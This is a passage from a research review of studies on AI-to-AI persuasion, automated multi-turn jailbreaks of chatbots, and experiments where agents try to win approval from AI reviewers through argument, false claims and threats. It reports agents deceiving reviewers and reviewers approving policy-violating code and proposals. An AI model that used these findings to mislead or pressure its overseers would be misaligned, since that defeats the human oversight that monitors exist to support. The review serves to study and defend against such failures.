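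The researchers then tested what made the extra text persuasive, using one small model as the persuader and another, Qwen2.5-7B, as the target. The target switched to the wrong answer 46.3% of the time without the reasoning and 65.8% with it. Replacing the reasoning with the same amount of meaningless filler gave a rate of 62.3%, and repeating the conclusion over the same length gave 70.9%. Substituting another model's reasoning about the same question lowered the rate to 32.4%, less than with no reasoning, so content still mattered somewhat. The mismatch between the reasoning and the conclusion seems to have made the target less likely to switch.

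Zhao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the target's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes when a language model produces the next word. In one example, each token (a word or part of a word) in the persuader's conclusion received 0.63% of the attention in the final layer, while each token in the persuader's explanation received 0.03%. Confident phrases also drew a lot of attention. When the researchers hid the conclusion but left the explanation in place, the target returned to its original answer.

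This fits the filler result, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. As the researchers acknowledge, attention to a piece of text does not prove that the text influenced the answer, and hiding the conclusion also hides which answer the persuader wanted. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024 that doesn't reason before answering, and it had to reply with a single letter. I would not expect filler to persuade a strong reasoning model as often. The study did not test this in a long conversation, and nearly all its experiments used a single message.

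### Passing an argument along

Arguments often reach an agent through another agent. Zhao and colleagues had one model try to persuade a second, which then argued to a third for whatever answer it then held. On exam questions, going through the intermediary usually lowered the rate of persuasion. In one chain, the first model persuaded the last 54.2% of the time directly, but only 19.6% of the time through the intermediary. On contested claims, the intermediary sometimes raised the rate slightly, in one chain from 63.9% to 65.5%.

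The researchers also varied the number of steps, always starting from Llama-3-8B and ending with DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model.

| Steps from first model to last | Contested claims | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct) | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 23.5% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 8.2% |
| 4 | 21.2% | 5.7% |

The tripling on contested claims may not be due to chain length alone, because adding intermediaries also changes which model addresses DeepSeek-R1. In the direct case, that model is Llama-3-8B. In the longer chains, it is the last intermediary, which may be more persuasive in general or to DeepSeek-R1 in particular. Swapping the order of the two intermediaries in the three-step chain lowered the rate from 31.7% to 22.2%, so the choice of final speaker probably matters. The exam results suggest that passing a false claim through other models makes it little more persuasive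 when the target knows the right answer.

### Finding the turn at which a target gave way

Researchers can ask a target for its view after every message. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested six models. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, made 82.5% of its belief changes at the first persuasive message. Targets' stated confidence tended to fall gradually before they changed their answer, so a drop could serve as a warning. But asking for a confidence score also made the models easier to persuade.

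Another weakness of stated views is that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to, can look just like persuasion. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested ten models in five-turn conversations with a simulated user. When the user debated with them, the models conceded points from the first turn. When the user pressed them directly for their opinion, they usually said at first that they had none, then drifted towards the user's side. Models that give in early may therefore be acting out of politeness, while those that give in later may have been pressed until they dropped a stock reply. A wrong approval does the same harm whatever the cause, but the remedy may differ. For example, the targets in *Persuade Me if You Can* that recovered when they saw the original claim again needed a reminder more than a counterargument.

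Targets can also change their stance without saying so. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), researchers separately questioned models that were discussing policy in a network and detected changes of stance that the models rarely stated in their posts.

A linear probe uses a model's internal activity instead of asking the model questions. As a language model processes a text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for each token. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers set the weights using labeled examples, such as conversations in which the target was or was not persuaded. This doesn't change the model, and the probe adds almost no computation if the activity is already available.

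In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained such probes on the activity of Llama-3.2-3B, using about 100 synthetic conversations of each kind. They then ran the probe after each turn of new conversations. In one, a person urged another to give to charity. The probe's estimated probability of persuasion correctly fell sharply at the turn where the second person refused. It then rose again when the two exchanged friendly goodbyes, because the probe did not distinguish these from agreement.

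Across each set of conversations, the researchers looked for the turn where the probe best separated persuaded from unpersuaded targets. In the human charity conversations, which averaged 20 turns, this was around turns 8 to 12, when people typically said whether they would donate. In a set of conversations between GPT models, it was the last one or two turns, and the probe separated the two groups perfectly at the second-last turn. These models usually stayed sceptical until the end and then decided. This differs from the early shifts in the belief experiments, perhaps because the GPT conversations were written to reach a resolution.

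The probe read Llama's activity while Llama processed a transcript of a conversation between others. It found the point at which the text revealed the outcome, which may not be the point at which the target's own processing changed. Jaipersaud and colleagues expect probes to be most useful when they run on a model as it takes part in a conversation. An overseer would need to use them this way.

Truth probes run during a live conversation can also be hard to interpret. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. Representations of general knowledge unrelated to the conversation mostly stayed the same. If a truth probe gives a different reading after forty messages, the overseer's beliefs may have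 changed, or the probe may no longer measure the same thing. A developer would have to test the probe on long conversations to know which.

### Drift without a persuader

Models can change during a conversation even when nobody is arguing for anything. One example is persona drift, a model's gradual departure from the role that its developer or user assigned to it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one proposed cause, that the instructions at the start make up a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows, and the later text comes to outweigh them. This could affect AI overseers too, because their policies are usually given in those initial instructions.

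Li and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama-2-70B, a weak model, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). More recent work suggests that drift depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in the internal activity of three models that tracks how closely they keep to their usual role as an assistant. In 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each type of subject, the models drifted far from that role when a simulated user talked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI, but only slightly during coding or writing work.

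Those conversations were too short for the result to be reassuring about code review. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, mostly in tone and in how they presented themselves. Some began to drift almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed over up to 1,500 steps. Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted which models would drift. Condensing the history, as developers do when a session outgrows the context window, did not reliably restore the original behaviour.

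These studies did not measure whether a reviewer that adopts a more casual tone after a thousand steps still applies its policy correctly. But drift makes the persuasion experiments harder to interpret. If an overseer makes more mistakes in its tenth exchange than in its first, the cause may be the agent's arguments or the length of the conversation. Separating the two would require a control conversation of equal length about something harmless. Geng and colleagues' reading experiment comes closest to such a control, and it also found changes.

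### When a changed answer is a mistake

Most of the targets in these experiments, like Cheng and You's, were giving opinions and had no policy to break, so a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake. Models also seem harder to persuade in clear cases. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B changed their decision in almost half of the morally ambiguous scenarios, but persuasion had little effect when the right choice was obvious. This is some reason to expect that an overseer would be harder to sway when the rule and the violation are both clear. Agents would have more to gain from borderline proposals, where a word such as "necessary" leaves room for argument. The study also found that persuasion made Claude 3 Haiku more likely to break half of the moral rules it tested, including "Do not break promises".

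Experiments on factual questions come closer to measuring error, because a model that is persuaded to replace a correct exam answer with a wrong one has clearly got worse. Some changes are corrections, so *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tests models with both misleading and corrective arguments. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) trains models to resist misleading arguments and accept corrective ones.

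For an overseer, the equivalent test would include forbidden proposals backed by good arguments and permitted proposals that the overseer had wrongly rejected. The percentages for GPT-5 and Claude combine both kinds of change, so a shift of 54.7% could mean that the model is easily misled, that it responds to good reasons, or both. Only a test with known right answers can distinguish these explanations.

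## Automated multi-turn attacks on chatbots as evidence

Mistakes are easier to identify in attacks on chatbots than in most of the belief experiments. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A chatbot that gives detailed help with such a request has made a mistake, whatever arguments came first. These trained refusals are called guardrails, and getting a model past them is usually called jailbreaking. In an automated attack, another model writes the attacker's messages.

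There is also far more evidence of this kind. Smith and colleagues note that research on interactions between AI systems has dealt almost exclusively with jailbreaking. They therefore treat jailbreaking as a separate form of influence and leave it out of their own experiments on AI reviewers. How well the results of attacks on chatbots apply to overseers depends on how similar refusing a request is to rejecting a proposal.

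### Four reasoning models against nine chatbots

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) attack nine widely used chatbots. They prepared 70 harmful requests in seven categories, including cybercrime, poisons and self-harm. The attacker received general instructions and one request as its goal, then held a ten-turn conversation with the target without human help. Running every combination of attacker, target and request produced 25,200 replies (4 × 9 × 70 × 10).

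Three models scored each reply for harm from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for guidance that a layperson could follow, and the researchers averaged the scores. On a sample of 100 replies, these averages agreed closely with the researchers' own scores.

The paper's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got a top-scoring reply at least once, from any target, under any attacker. It is not the share of attacks that worked. Each request got 360 replies across 36 conversations, and a single top score among them was enough. If only 1% of replies had reached the top score, scattered at random, about 97% of the requests would still have had at least one. The real share was higher than 1%, but the calculation shows that the headline rate is a poor guide to how often a single conversation succeeded.

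The rates for individual targets are more informative, and the table gives them for seven of the nine targets. Each rate is the share of the 70 requests for which at least one of the four attackers got a top-scoring reply from that target.

| Target | Requests with a top-scoring reply |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86% |
| o4-mini | 34.29% |
| GPT-4o | 61.43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% |
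| Qwen3 30B | 71.43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |

Claude Sonnet 4 complied with two requests and DeepSeek-V3 with 63, although both faced the same attackers with the same goals. The attackers' success rates differed almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring reply from at least one target on 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on 12.86%. Qwen3 often told the target what it was trying to do, or lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

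The researchers ran two controls. In the first, they put the 70 requests to the targets directly. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most top-scoring replies, but only to three requests (4.28%), so the targets would not have helped just anyone who asked. However, the attackers had many more chances, because each target gave 40 replies per request under attack (four attackers with ten turns each). Repeating the same direct request would have added little, because the researchers ran the models at a setting that makes replies nearly the same each time. Forty differently worded messages might have added more, even without gradual persuasion.

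The second control used DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, as the attacker on a random subset of the requests. Only four of 900 replies reached the top score, and the average harm score was 0.885. DeepSeek-R1, built from the same base model, averaged 1.845. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential to these attacks. Reasoning probably helps, but it isn't enough, since Qwen3 235B also reasons but averaged only 0.55.

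The attackers also did not seem able to succeed when given only a brief order to jailbreak the target. Most of the persuasive strategies they used came from the longer instructions. So the study shows that these models could carry out an attack with little supervision, but not that they would have worked out how on their own.

The most useful result for oversight comes from a small test of a defence. Hagendorff and colleagues attached a fixed reminder to every message the target received, telling it to refuse firmly if anything earlier in the conversation had asked for harmful behaviour or built up to it. DeepSeek-R1 then attacked with ten of the requests, and only five of its 900 messages got a top-scoring reply. The average of the highest scores fell less sharply, from 4.019 to 2.552, so the targets still gave partial help. The researchers leave open whether the reminder also made the targets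 less useful for ordinary requests, and an attacker designed with the reminder in mind might do better.

All nine targets date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and developers now train models against automated attackers. *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, describes a model that searches frontier models for weaknesses so that developers can make them more robust. Newer targets tend to resist attacks better, though unevenly. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) ran two published attacks for five turns on 159 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded on 80.5% and 32.7% of the requests against Llama-3.3-70B, an older model. Against two newer models, the rates were 13.8% and 8.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 46.5% and 26.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

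### A model against its own copy

*LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a milder kind of forbidden output. Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20 each attacked the other two and a copy of itself, pushing the target to write a one-sided essay against an established scientific or historical conclusion. The six topics were creationism, a flat Earth, denial of human-caused climate change, the supposed dangers of vaccines, innate racial differences in intelligence, and Holocaust denial. Each of the nine attacker-target pairings had ten five-turn conversations on each topic, 540 in all.

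Qwen3.5 was also the judge. It counted a conversation as a successful attack if any of the target's five replies contained such an essay, even if the target later took it back. By this standard, 155 of the 540 attacks succeeded (29%). The table gives the rate for each pairing.

| Attacker | Against Grok 4.20 | Against Qwen3.5 | Against Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 5% | 30% |
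| Qwen3.5 | 15% | 28% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 40% | 65% |

Opus succeeded more often against its own copy than any attacker did against any other target. But these results give no sign that models are especially good at persuading themselves, which would be a particular problem for companies that use one model as both agent and overseer. Opus was the most successful attacker in general, averaging 41%, and the most permissive target, averaging 51%. Those averages are 12 and 22 points above the overall rate of 29%. Adding both differences to the overall rate predicts 63% for Opus against itself, and the observed rate was 65%. The same calculation for Qwen3.5 predicts 30%, and the observed rate was 28%.

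The first turn provides a rough baseline, because the attacker has asked for the essay but has barely begun to argue. Targets wrote the essay on that turn in 6% of conversations. Opus did so in 17%, rising to 51% by the fifth turn, so most of its failures came after the attacker had pressed it.

The topic mattered as much as the choice of models. Attackers obtained essays for creationism in 53 of 90 conversations, for a flat Earth in 49 and for climate denial in 31. They mostly failed on the other three topics, obtaining 11 essays on race and intelligence, 10 on vaccines and one on the Holocaust.

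Some of these low numbers reflect refusals by the attacker, not the target. The researchers checked whether each attacker's first message contained the request. Grok's always did. Opus made the request in 83% of the conversations about the Holocaust and in all the others. Qwen3.5 made it in 13 of 30 conversations about race and in none of the 29 about the Holocaust that the researchers classified. Because Qwen3.5 so often left out the request, its results as an attacker on these topics are poor evidence that the targets have strong guardrails.

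The other two attackers' results are better evidence. In their 60 conversations on each topic, they got no essays on the Holocaust, four on race and seven on vaccines. These guardrails therefore held up well against attackers that rarely refused to make the request.

The higher rates are open to more doubt. The judge counted essays with a disclaimer as successes, and Opus often insisted on keeping a note that its climate essay was one-sided. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that a judge stricter about disclaimers would lower the rates for creationism, climate denial and a flat Earth more than the others. It is also debatable whether writing a one-sided essay for creationism is a failure, since a student preparing for a debate might properly ask for one. In the other direction, a length limit cut off some of Opus's messages as an attacker, which probably lowered its success rate.

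### The capability gap

Many oversight plans have a weaker model check a stronger one, so it matters whether stronger attackers usually succeed. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets, with 29 different targets. They measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They first removed the attackers' refusals, so that an unwilling attacker would not look like a weak one.

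The attackers used four published methods on 50 harmful requests. A request counted as a success if any of up to 25 tries worked, and the researchers took the best method for each pair. The rates therefore measure how often a persistent attacker succeeds, not the chance that a single conversation does.

The models were compared on a log-odds scale. If a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, its log-odds are the natural logarithm of its odds of a correct answer, p / (1 − p). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. The scale has no upper limit and stretches differences near the top, so going from 90% to 95% counts as a bigger improvement than going from 50% to 55%.

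The capability gap is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. Suppose an attacker scores 80% and a target 60%. The attacker's odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so its log-odds are 1.39. The target's odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so its log-odds are 0.41. The gap is about 0.98.

Panfilov and colleagues found that the log-odds of a successful attack rise roughly in a straight line with this gap. The median line across the targets, leaving out four that did not fit, was

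log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

For a gap of 0.98, this gives 0.91, which converts back to a success rate of about 71%. The table compares this with an even match and a stronger target.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Capability gap | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0.98 | 71% |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | −0.98 | 8% |

If the same line described overseers, a company that used a cheap model to check an expensive one would be in the first row. Every release of a stronger model would also make the overseers already in use easier to persuade. Panfilov and colleagues conclude the same about chatbots and recommend retesting existing systems whenever a substantially stronger open model appears.

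The four targets that didn't fit the trend were early Llama models from Meta, which resisted attackers much stronger than themselves. The researchers think safety training explains this. The Llama 2 models tended to refuse too many requests, including some harmless ones, and Meta had probably trained Llama 3 8B on attacks. Later Llama models followed the trend.

The other studies contain more exceptions. DeepSeek-V3 is a stronger model than Llama 3.1 70B on general tests, but Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers got top-scoring replies from it on 90% of requests and from Llama on only 33%. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 was both the strongest attacker and the most permissive target, whereas the trend predicts that strong attackers are also resistant targets.

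Nogueira and colleagues also tested attackers of different sizes from one model family against the same target, Qwen3.5-397B. Attackers with about 4, 35 and 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) succeeded 27%, 27% and 28% of the time, so a hundredfold increase in size made almost no difference. An older attacker, Qwen2.5-7B, succeeded only 10% of the time.

The target's age mattered far more than its size. Attackers' success rates rose by at most nine points when the target was the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model instead of the largest one. Against the older Qwen2.5-7B, every attacker, including a copy of the same model, succeeded at least 78% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B is larger than the 4-billion-parameter model, so size can't explain why it was so much easier to attack. Nogueira and colleagues attribute the difference to newer safety training.

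Training can also strengthen an attacker in ways a general exam wouldn't detect. In *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026), a small model trained as an attacker got a larger agent to take forbidden actions through conversation alone.

The capability gap is a reasonable basis for a first guess when nothing else is known about two models, but these exceptions make it unsafe as a rule for choosing overseers. Part of the trend may come from safety training, because developers of the most capable models may also put more work into their guardrails. If so, an overseer might do better or worse than the trend predicts, depending on its safety training.

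### Gradual conversation or more tries

Multi-turn attacks usually succeed more often than single messages. Many researchers attribute this to the gradual build-up of the conversation, but having more tries could also raise the success rate. *AutoAdv* (2025), for example, reports a success rate of 86% over five turns compared with 35% for a single turn, and attributes the difference to the attacker's ability to adapt and to steer the target step by step. Yet five independent tries, each with a 35% chance, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real tries are rarely independent, so gradual conversation may still have contributed, but the comparison can't show whether it did.

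Panfilov and colleagues gave each attack method the same number of queries. Their one multi-turn method did worse overall than two of the three single-turn methods, though it did comparatively well against the most resistant targets. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that a multi-turn attack's measured success depends partly on how many tries it gets and on which judge scores it.

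Successes tend to come early in the conversation, which suggests that a slow build-up is not essential. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiments, targets had written the forbidden essay in 22% of conversations by the second turn, 26% by the third and 29% by the fifth. Hagendorff and colleagues found that attacks did no better with more than ten turns than with ten. In *PsychJail* (2026), the average successful attack needed between 1.20 and 1.37 turns, depending on the target, although training had rewarded the attacker for succeeding quickly.

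Even when an attack takes several turns, the early ones may not be needed by the end. Wei and colleagues found that, on average, about half of the attacker's messages were enough to get equally far with the target in a new conversation. They point out that the attacker may still have needed the earlier turns to find out what would work. In that case, the conversation helped the attacker search but did not gradually weaken the target's resistance.

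Some evidence does suggest that gradual build-up helps attacks succeed. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) tested an attack with and without the conversation history, and concluded that the attack's success depends on that history. But the target was the small model Llama 3 8B, and the attack was designed to use the history, so the result may not apply to other attacks. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), whether multi-turn testing found failures more often than single-turn testing depended on the task and the target, but later turns always revealed some new kinds of failure.

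More turns clearly help attackers, but much of the benefit seems to come from having more tries and from learning how the target responds. An agent gets both advantages whenever it can resubmit its work to an overseer after a refusal. Keeping conversations short is a partial defence. Ending those in Nogueira and colleagues' study after two turns would have prevented only about a quarter of the successful attacks.

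### From chatbots to overseers

Overseers are often the same models as chatbots, which is the main reason to expect them to share these weaknesses. Claude Code's monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also works as a chatbot. When a developer gives a model a new role through written instructions, the model keeps most of its tendencies, including going along with people who sound reasonable. Overseers also reread the conversation before each decision, as chatbots do. The kind of conversation that leads a chatbot to reverse a refusal could therefore plausibly lead a reviewer to approve something it had rejected.

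However, a chatbot's main job is to help the person it is talking to, and Hagendorff and colleagues told their targets only that they were helpful assistants. Most people who ask a chatbot a strange question have an innocent reason, so a chatbot can reasonably assume good intent. An overseer can be warned in its instructions that the agent is seeking approval and may be misleading it. The fixed reminder, the closest thing to a test of such a warning, greatly reduced the most harmful replies.

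That result may be too encouraging, because the reminder was to watch for something the targets could already recognise. A chatbot that notices a conversation turning towards poisons knows what to refuse, but a suspicious reviewer still has to find the security flaw in code that looks normal, without knowing where to look.

Persuading a monitor to approve a harmful action also differs from persuading a chatbot to write harmful text. Safety training uses many examples of dangerous content to teach a model to refuse it, so an attacker who wants such content has to overcome a specific reluctance. Approving a code change triggers no such reluctance, and most of the changes a reviewer approves are fine. Nellessen and Kachman note that refusals learned in chat do not reliably carry over to a model's own actions as an agent. There is even less reason to expect them to carry over to its verdicts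 on another agent's actions.

This difference could make overseers easier to influence than chatbots. An attacker needs a long, detailed answer from a chatbot and may get only a vague one, whereas it needs just one word of approval from a reviewer. Opus could add a disclaimer to a climate essay it writes, which is arguably a partial success for the guardrail, but a reviewer that approves a dangerous change with a warning has still approved it.

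An overseer usually has something to check, unlike a chatbot, which can't verify who its user is or why they want to know something. A code reviewer can read the code and run tests, and a privacy reviewer can compare a proposal with a written policy. If the agent argues that a flaw is harmless, the reviewer can look at the flaw again, but this helps only if the reviewer does so.

Developers also decide what an overseer reads. The attackers in these studies could write whatever they liked for five or ten turns, and the targets read all of it. Claude Code's monitor never sees the agent's prose, so most of these attacks could not be tried on it. The evidence from chatbots is more relevant to reviewers that discuss a decision with the agent, and to judges that read a long defence of an answer.

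The attack studies also provide some evidence about models as overseers, because the researchers used models as judges. In Hagendorff and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash was a target and gave replies with the top harm score to 71% of the requests. It was also one of the three judges whose average scores agreed closely with those of the human raters. When DeepSeek-R1 was the attacker, it often recognised that the target had given it something harmful and withdrew on ethical grounds. A model may therefore recognise harm in a finished conversation even if it would have given in to the attacker as a participant. But the judges had an easier task than many overseers do, since nobody was trying to persuade them.

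A low jailbreak rate is also a poor predictor of how a model responds to arguments in general. Claude Sonnet 4 was by far the most resistant target in Hagendorff and colleagues' study. But in Geng and colleagues' experiments, it changed its actions about 38% of the time when another model tried to persuade it with information, far more often than it gave in to jailbreak attempts. Some of its changes of action may not have been mistakes. Its guardrails protected it against requests that its developer had trained it to refuse, but many of an overseer's decisions don't involve such requests.

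## Experiments with AI reviewers who can approve or reject

Some researchers have tested AI reviewers by having an agent argue with them for approval. In 2025, *Evaluating AI Agent Persuasion of Safety Monitors* found that agents could often justify an action to a monitor in conversation and get it approved, even though the monitor's policy forbade it. Smith and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They ran nearly 44,000 conversations between an agent seeking approval and a reviewer whose policy called for rejection.

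### Three reviews that should end in rejection

The first setting is a data protection review at a fictional IT consultancy. An agent submits one of three proposals, such as a dashboard that scores employees on their use of the chat service Slack. The reviewer's policy is about 450 lines long and follows EU data protection law. Each proposal violates the policy in at least one way that requires rejection.

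In code review, the software either produces login tokens that an attacker could sometimes predict or makes rounding errors that leave 25 in 10,000 invoices off by a cent. Both versions pass the standard tests, but the reviewer can also run a security test that exposes the flaw.

In the third setting, the reviewer checks research methods by comparing a draft paper on impulsivity in dogs with the plan registered before the study. The draft reports only one of two required analyses, replaces the other with a published result from elsewhere, and states that it followed the plan.

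A one-cent error on a few invoices would do much less harm than a predictable login token, but approving either violates the reviewer's policy.

The six persuaders were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6. The three reviewers were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two smaller models, GPT-5.4 mini and Google's Gemma 4 31B. Each of the 18 persuader-reviewer pairs had about 100 conversations per proposal under each of four instructions. The persuaders reasoned before they wrote, but the reviewers had reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to influence.

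In the baseline conversations, the persuader presented the proposal neutrally and accepted the reviewer's decision. In the other three groups, or arms, it had to win approval. In the persuasion arm, it could use only arguments based on the documented facts, while in the deception arm it could also make false claims. In the coercion arm, it could make threats and had tools to carry them out, such as one for filing a complaint about the reviewer or a named employee. In all three arms, the instructions forbade the persuader to change the proposal or promise to fix it later, which removed the usual legitimate route to approval.

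Smith and colleagues asked six people with experience of product management, compliance or policy whether the data protection setting was realistic. The six recognised the back-and-forth between submitter and reviewer, but thought it unlikely that a submitter would knowingly propose something that broke the rules. None of their organisations had automated this kind of review.

### Two estimates of the effect

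Models don't always follow their instructions, so the researchers made two estimates. The first covers conversations in which the persuader tried to influence the reviewer as instructed. For persuasion, this means it argued for approval without making a false claim or offering to change the proposal. The researchers compared these conversations with baseline conversations in which the persuader also followed its instructions.

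The second estimate is the effect of giving the instruction, so it includes every conversation, even those in which the persuader refused or broke the rules. The table gives both estimates as the percentage-point rise in approvals over the baseline.

| Instruction | Influence attempted as instructed | Effect of giving the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | +35.5 | +31.2 |
| Persuasion | +17.7 | +18.9 |
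| Coercion | +15.0 | +5.7 |

Reviewers approved 900 of the 10,880 baseline proposals, or 8.3%. When the proposers were instructed to influence them, reviewers approved about 40% of proposals in the deception arm, 27% in the persuasion arm and 14% in the coercion arm.

The second estimate is safer to interpret causally because the researchers decided which instruction each persuader got. The first estimate uses only conversations selected by what the persuader then did, and these may differ from the rest in other ways. They make up 37% of the persuasion conversations, 58% of the deception ones and 20% of the coercion ones.

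This selection matters most for coercion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95% of its conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made a threat, so the 15-point figure comes almost entirely from the other four persuaders. A third calculation avoids the selection by dividing the instruction's effect on approvals by the rise in attempts it caused. In the full data, the coercion instruction raised approvals by 5.9 points and the share of conversations with a threat by about 62 points, so the estimated effect of an attempt is 5.9 / 0.62, or about 9.5 points. Smith and colleagues think even this is too high, because approvals also rose in coercion conversations without a threat. Allowing for that lowers the estimate to about 6 points.

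### The same persuader with different reviewers

The pooled figures hide large differences between reviewers. The next table averages the effect of the instruction over the six persuaders, in percentage points.

| Reviewer | Persuasion, data protection | Persuasion, code | Persuasion, methods | Deception, data protection | Deception, code | Deception, methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3 | +23 | +6 | −2 | +30 | +12 |
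| GPT-5.4 mini | +28 | +25 | +9 | +60 | +23 | +10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +23 | +34 | +16 | +53 | +41 | +20 |

In the data protection review, telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to deceive the reviewer raised approvals by 85 points when the reviewer was Gemma and by 83 points when it was GPT-5.4 mini. The same instruction lowered approvals by 10 points when the reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company that tested its reviewers only in this setting would conclude that Sonnet was safe to deploy.

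In code review, however, Sonnet's approvals rose by 57 points when Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade it and by 62.5 points when GPT-5.4 tried to deceive it. Grok 4.20's persuasion raised them by only 2 points. Sonnet's resistance therefore depended on both the task and the persuader, and no persuader was the most effective in every setting.

Persuasion had its largest effect in code review, which is surprising because code review had the strictest rules. Under the policy, reviewers had to ignore urgency and business pressure, and they could run a test that exposed the flaw. But the test showed only that the flaw existed, and the reviewer still had to decide whether it was serious enough to block the release. An overseer can therefore agree with the agent on every fact and still be persuaded to change its judgment of how serious a flaw is. Across the three settings, reviewers changed their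 rating of an issue's severity in about 60% of the approvals they gave in the persuasion and deception arms, compared with 1% of baseline approvals.

Sonnet was also the only model tested on a copy of itself. Its attempts at persuasion changed the copy's approvals by −5 points in data protection, +14.5 in code review and zero in methods review. As in the attacks on chatbots, there is no sign that a model is especially good at persuading copies of itself, although Sonnet was often reluctant to persuade.

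### False claims and threats

The persuasion instructions forbade making up facts, but 57% of the persuasion conversations contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% at baseline. The conversations with false claims accounted for 62% of approvals in the persuasion arm. The 18.9-point figure therefore measures the effect of telling a model to persuade, which often includes some deception.

A claim counts as false here if the documents in the scenario contradict it. When the researchers asked the persuaders afterwards, the persuaders admitted to false statements in only about a third of the persuasion conversations that contained a false claim. Some of the other false claims may have been mistakes rather than lies. The distinction matters little for an overseer, since an honest mistake can also lead to a wrong approval.

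Honest arguments also seem to have worked. GPT-5.4 made a false claim in only 13% of its persuasion conversations but won approval in 31% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same approval rate and made false claims in 80%. In GPT-5.4's conversations without a false claim, the approval rate works out to about 28%, against a baseline of 8%. This may overstate how well honest arguments work, because the researchers did not count claims as false if the documents neither supported nor contradicted them.

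Such claims were common in the deception arm of the code review. Reviewers there approved 48% of the time when a conversation contained a false claim and 44% when it didn't. The researchers read 30 of the approvals that involved no false claim. In 24 of them, the reviewer had rated the flaw as less serious at least partly because of something the persuader asserted about the wider system, which no document covered. In data protection, where the documents covered more, reviewers approved 48% of the time with a false claim and 16% without one. These comparisons are observational, so the conversations with false claims may have differed in other ways.

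Threats worked less well. When reviewers rejected a proposal after a threat, they pointed out the coercion in 80% of cases and wrote in 77% that it had no bearing on their assessment. Sonnet did both in almost every such rejection, while GPT-5.4 mini pointed out the coercion in 60% and wrote that it had no bearing in 53%.

Reviewers gave 943 approvals after threats. But in 99.7% of these cases, the reviewer approved in its first reply or after the persuader had also argued its case, and no reviewer gave the threat as its reason. A reviewer's stated reason may not be its real one, and Smith and colleagues suggest that an argument might let a reviewer yield to a threat without admitting it. Their comparison of persuaders makes this less likely. Kimi K2.6 made threats in 98% of its coercion conversations and Claude Opus 4.6 in almost none, but both won approval 18% of the time. Grok and Gemini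 made threats in all of theirs and won approval less often, 12% and 13% of the time.

An independent experiment also found that false claims work better than pressure. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers 130 customer requests, such as insurance claims, each missing one required piece of evidence. They instructed the reviewers to apply the criteria to a verified fact sheet, and labelled the customer's note as unverified. Arguments, emotional appeals, and insults with a threat raised wrong approvals by at most 3.1 points when they contained no new facts. A made-up fact that filled the gap raised them by 5.7 to 22.1 points in the four model families tested with reasoning off.

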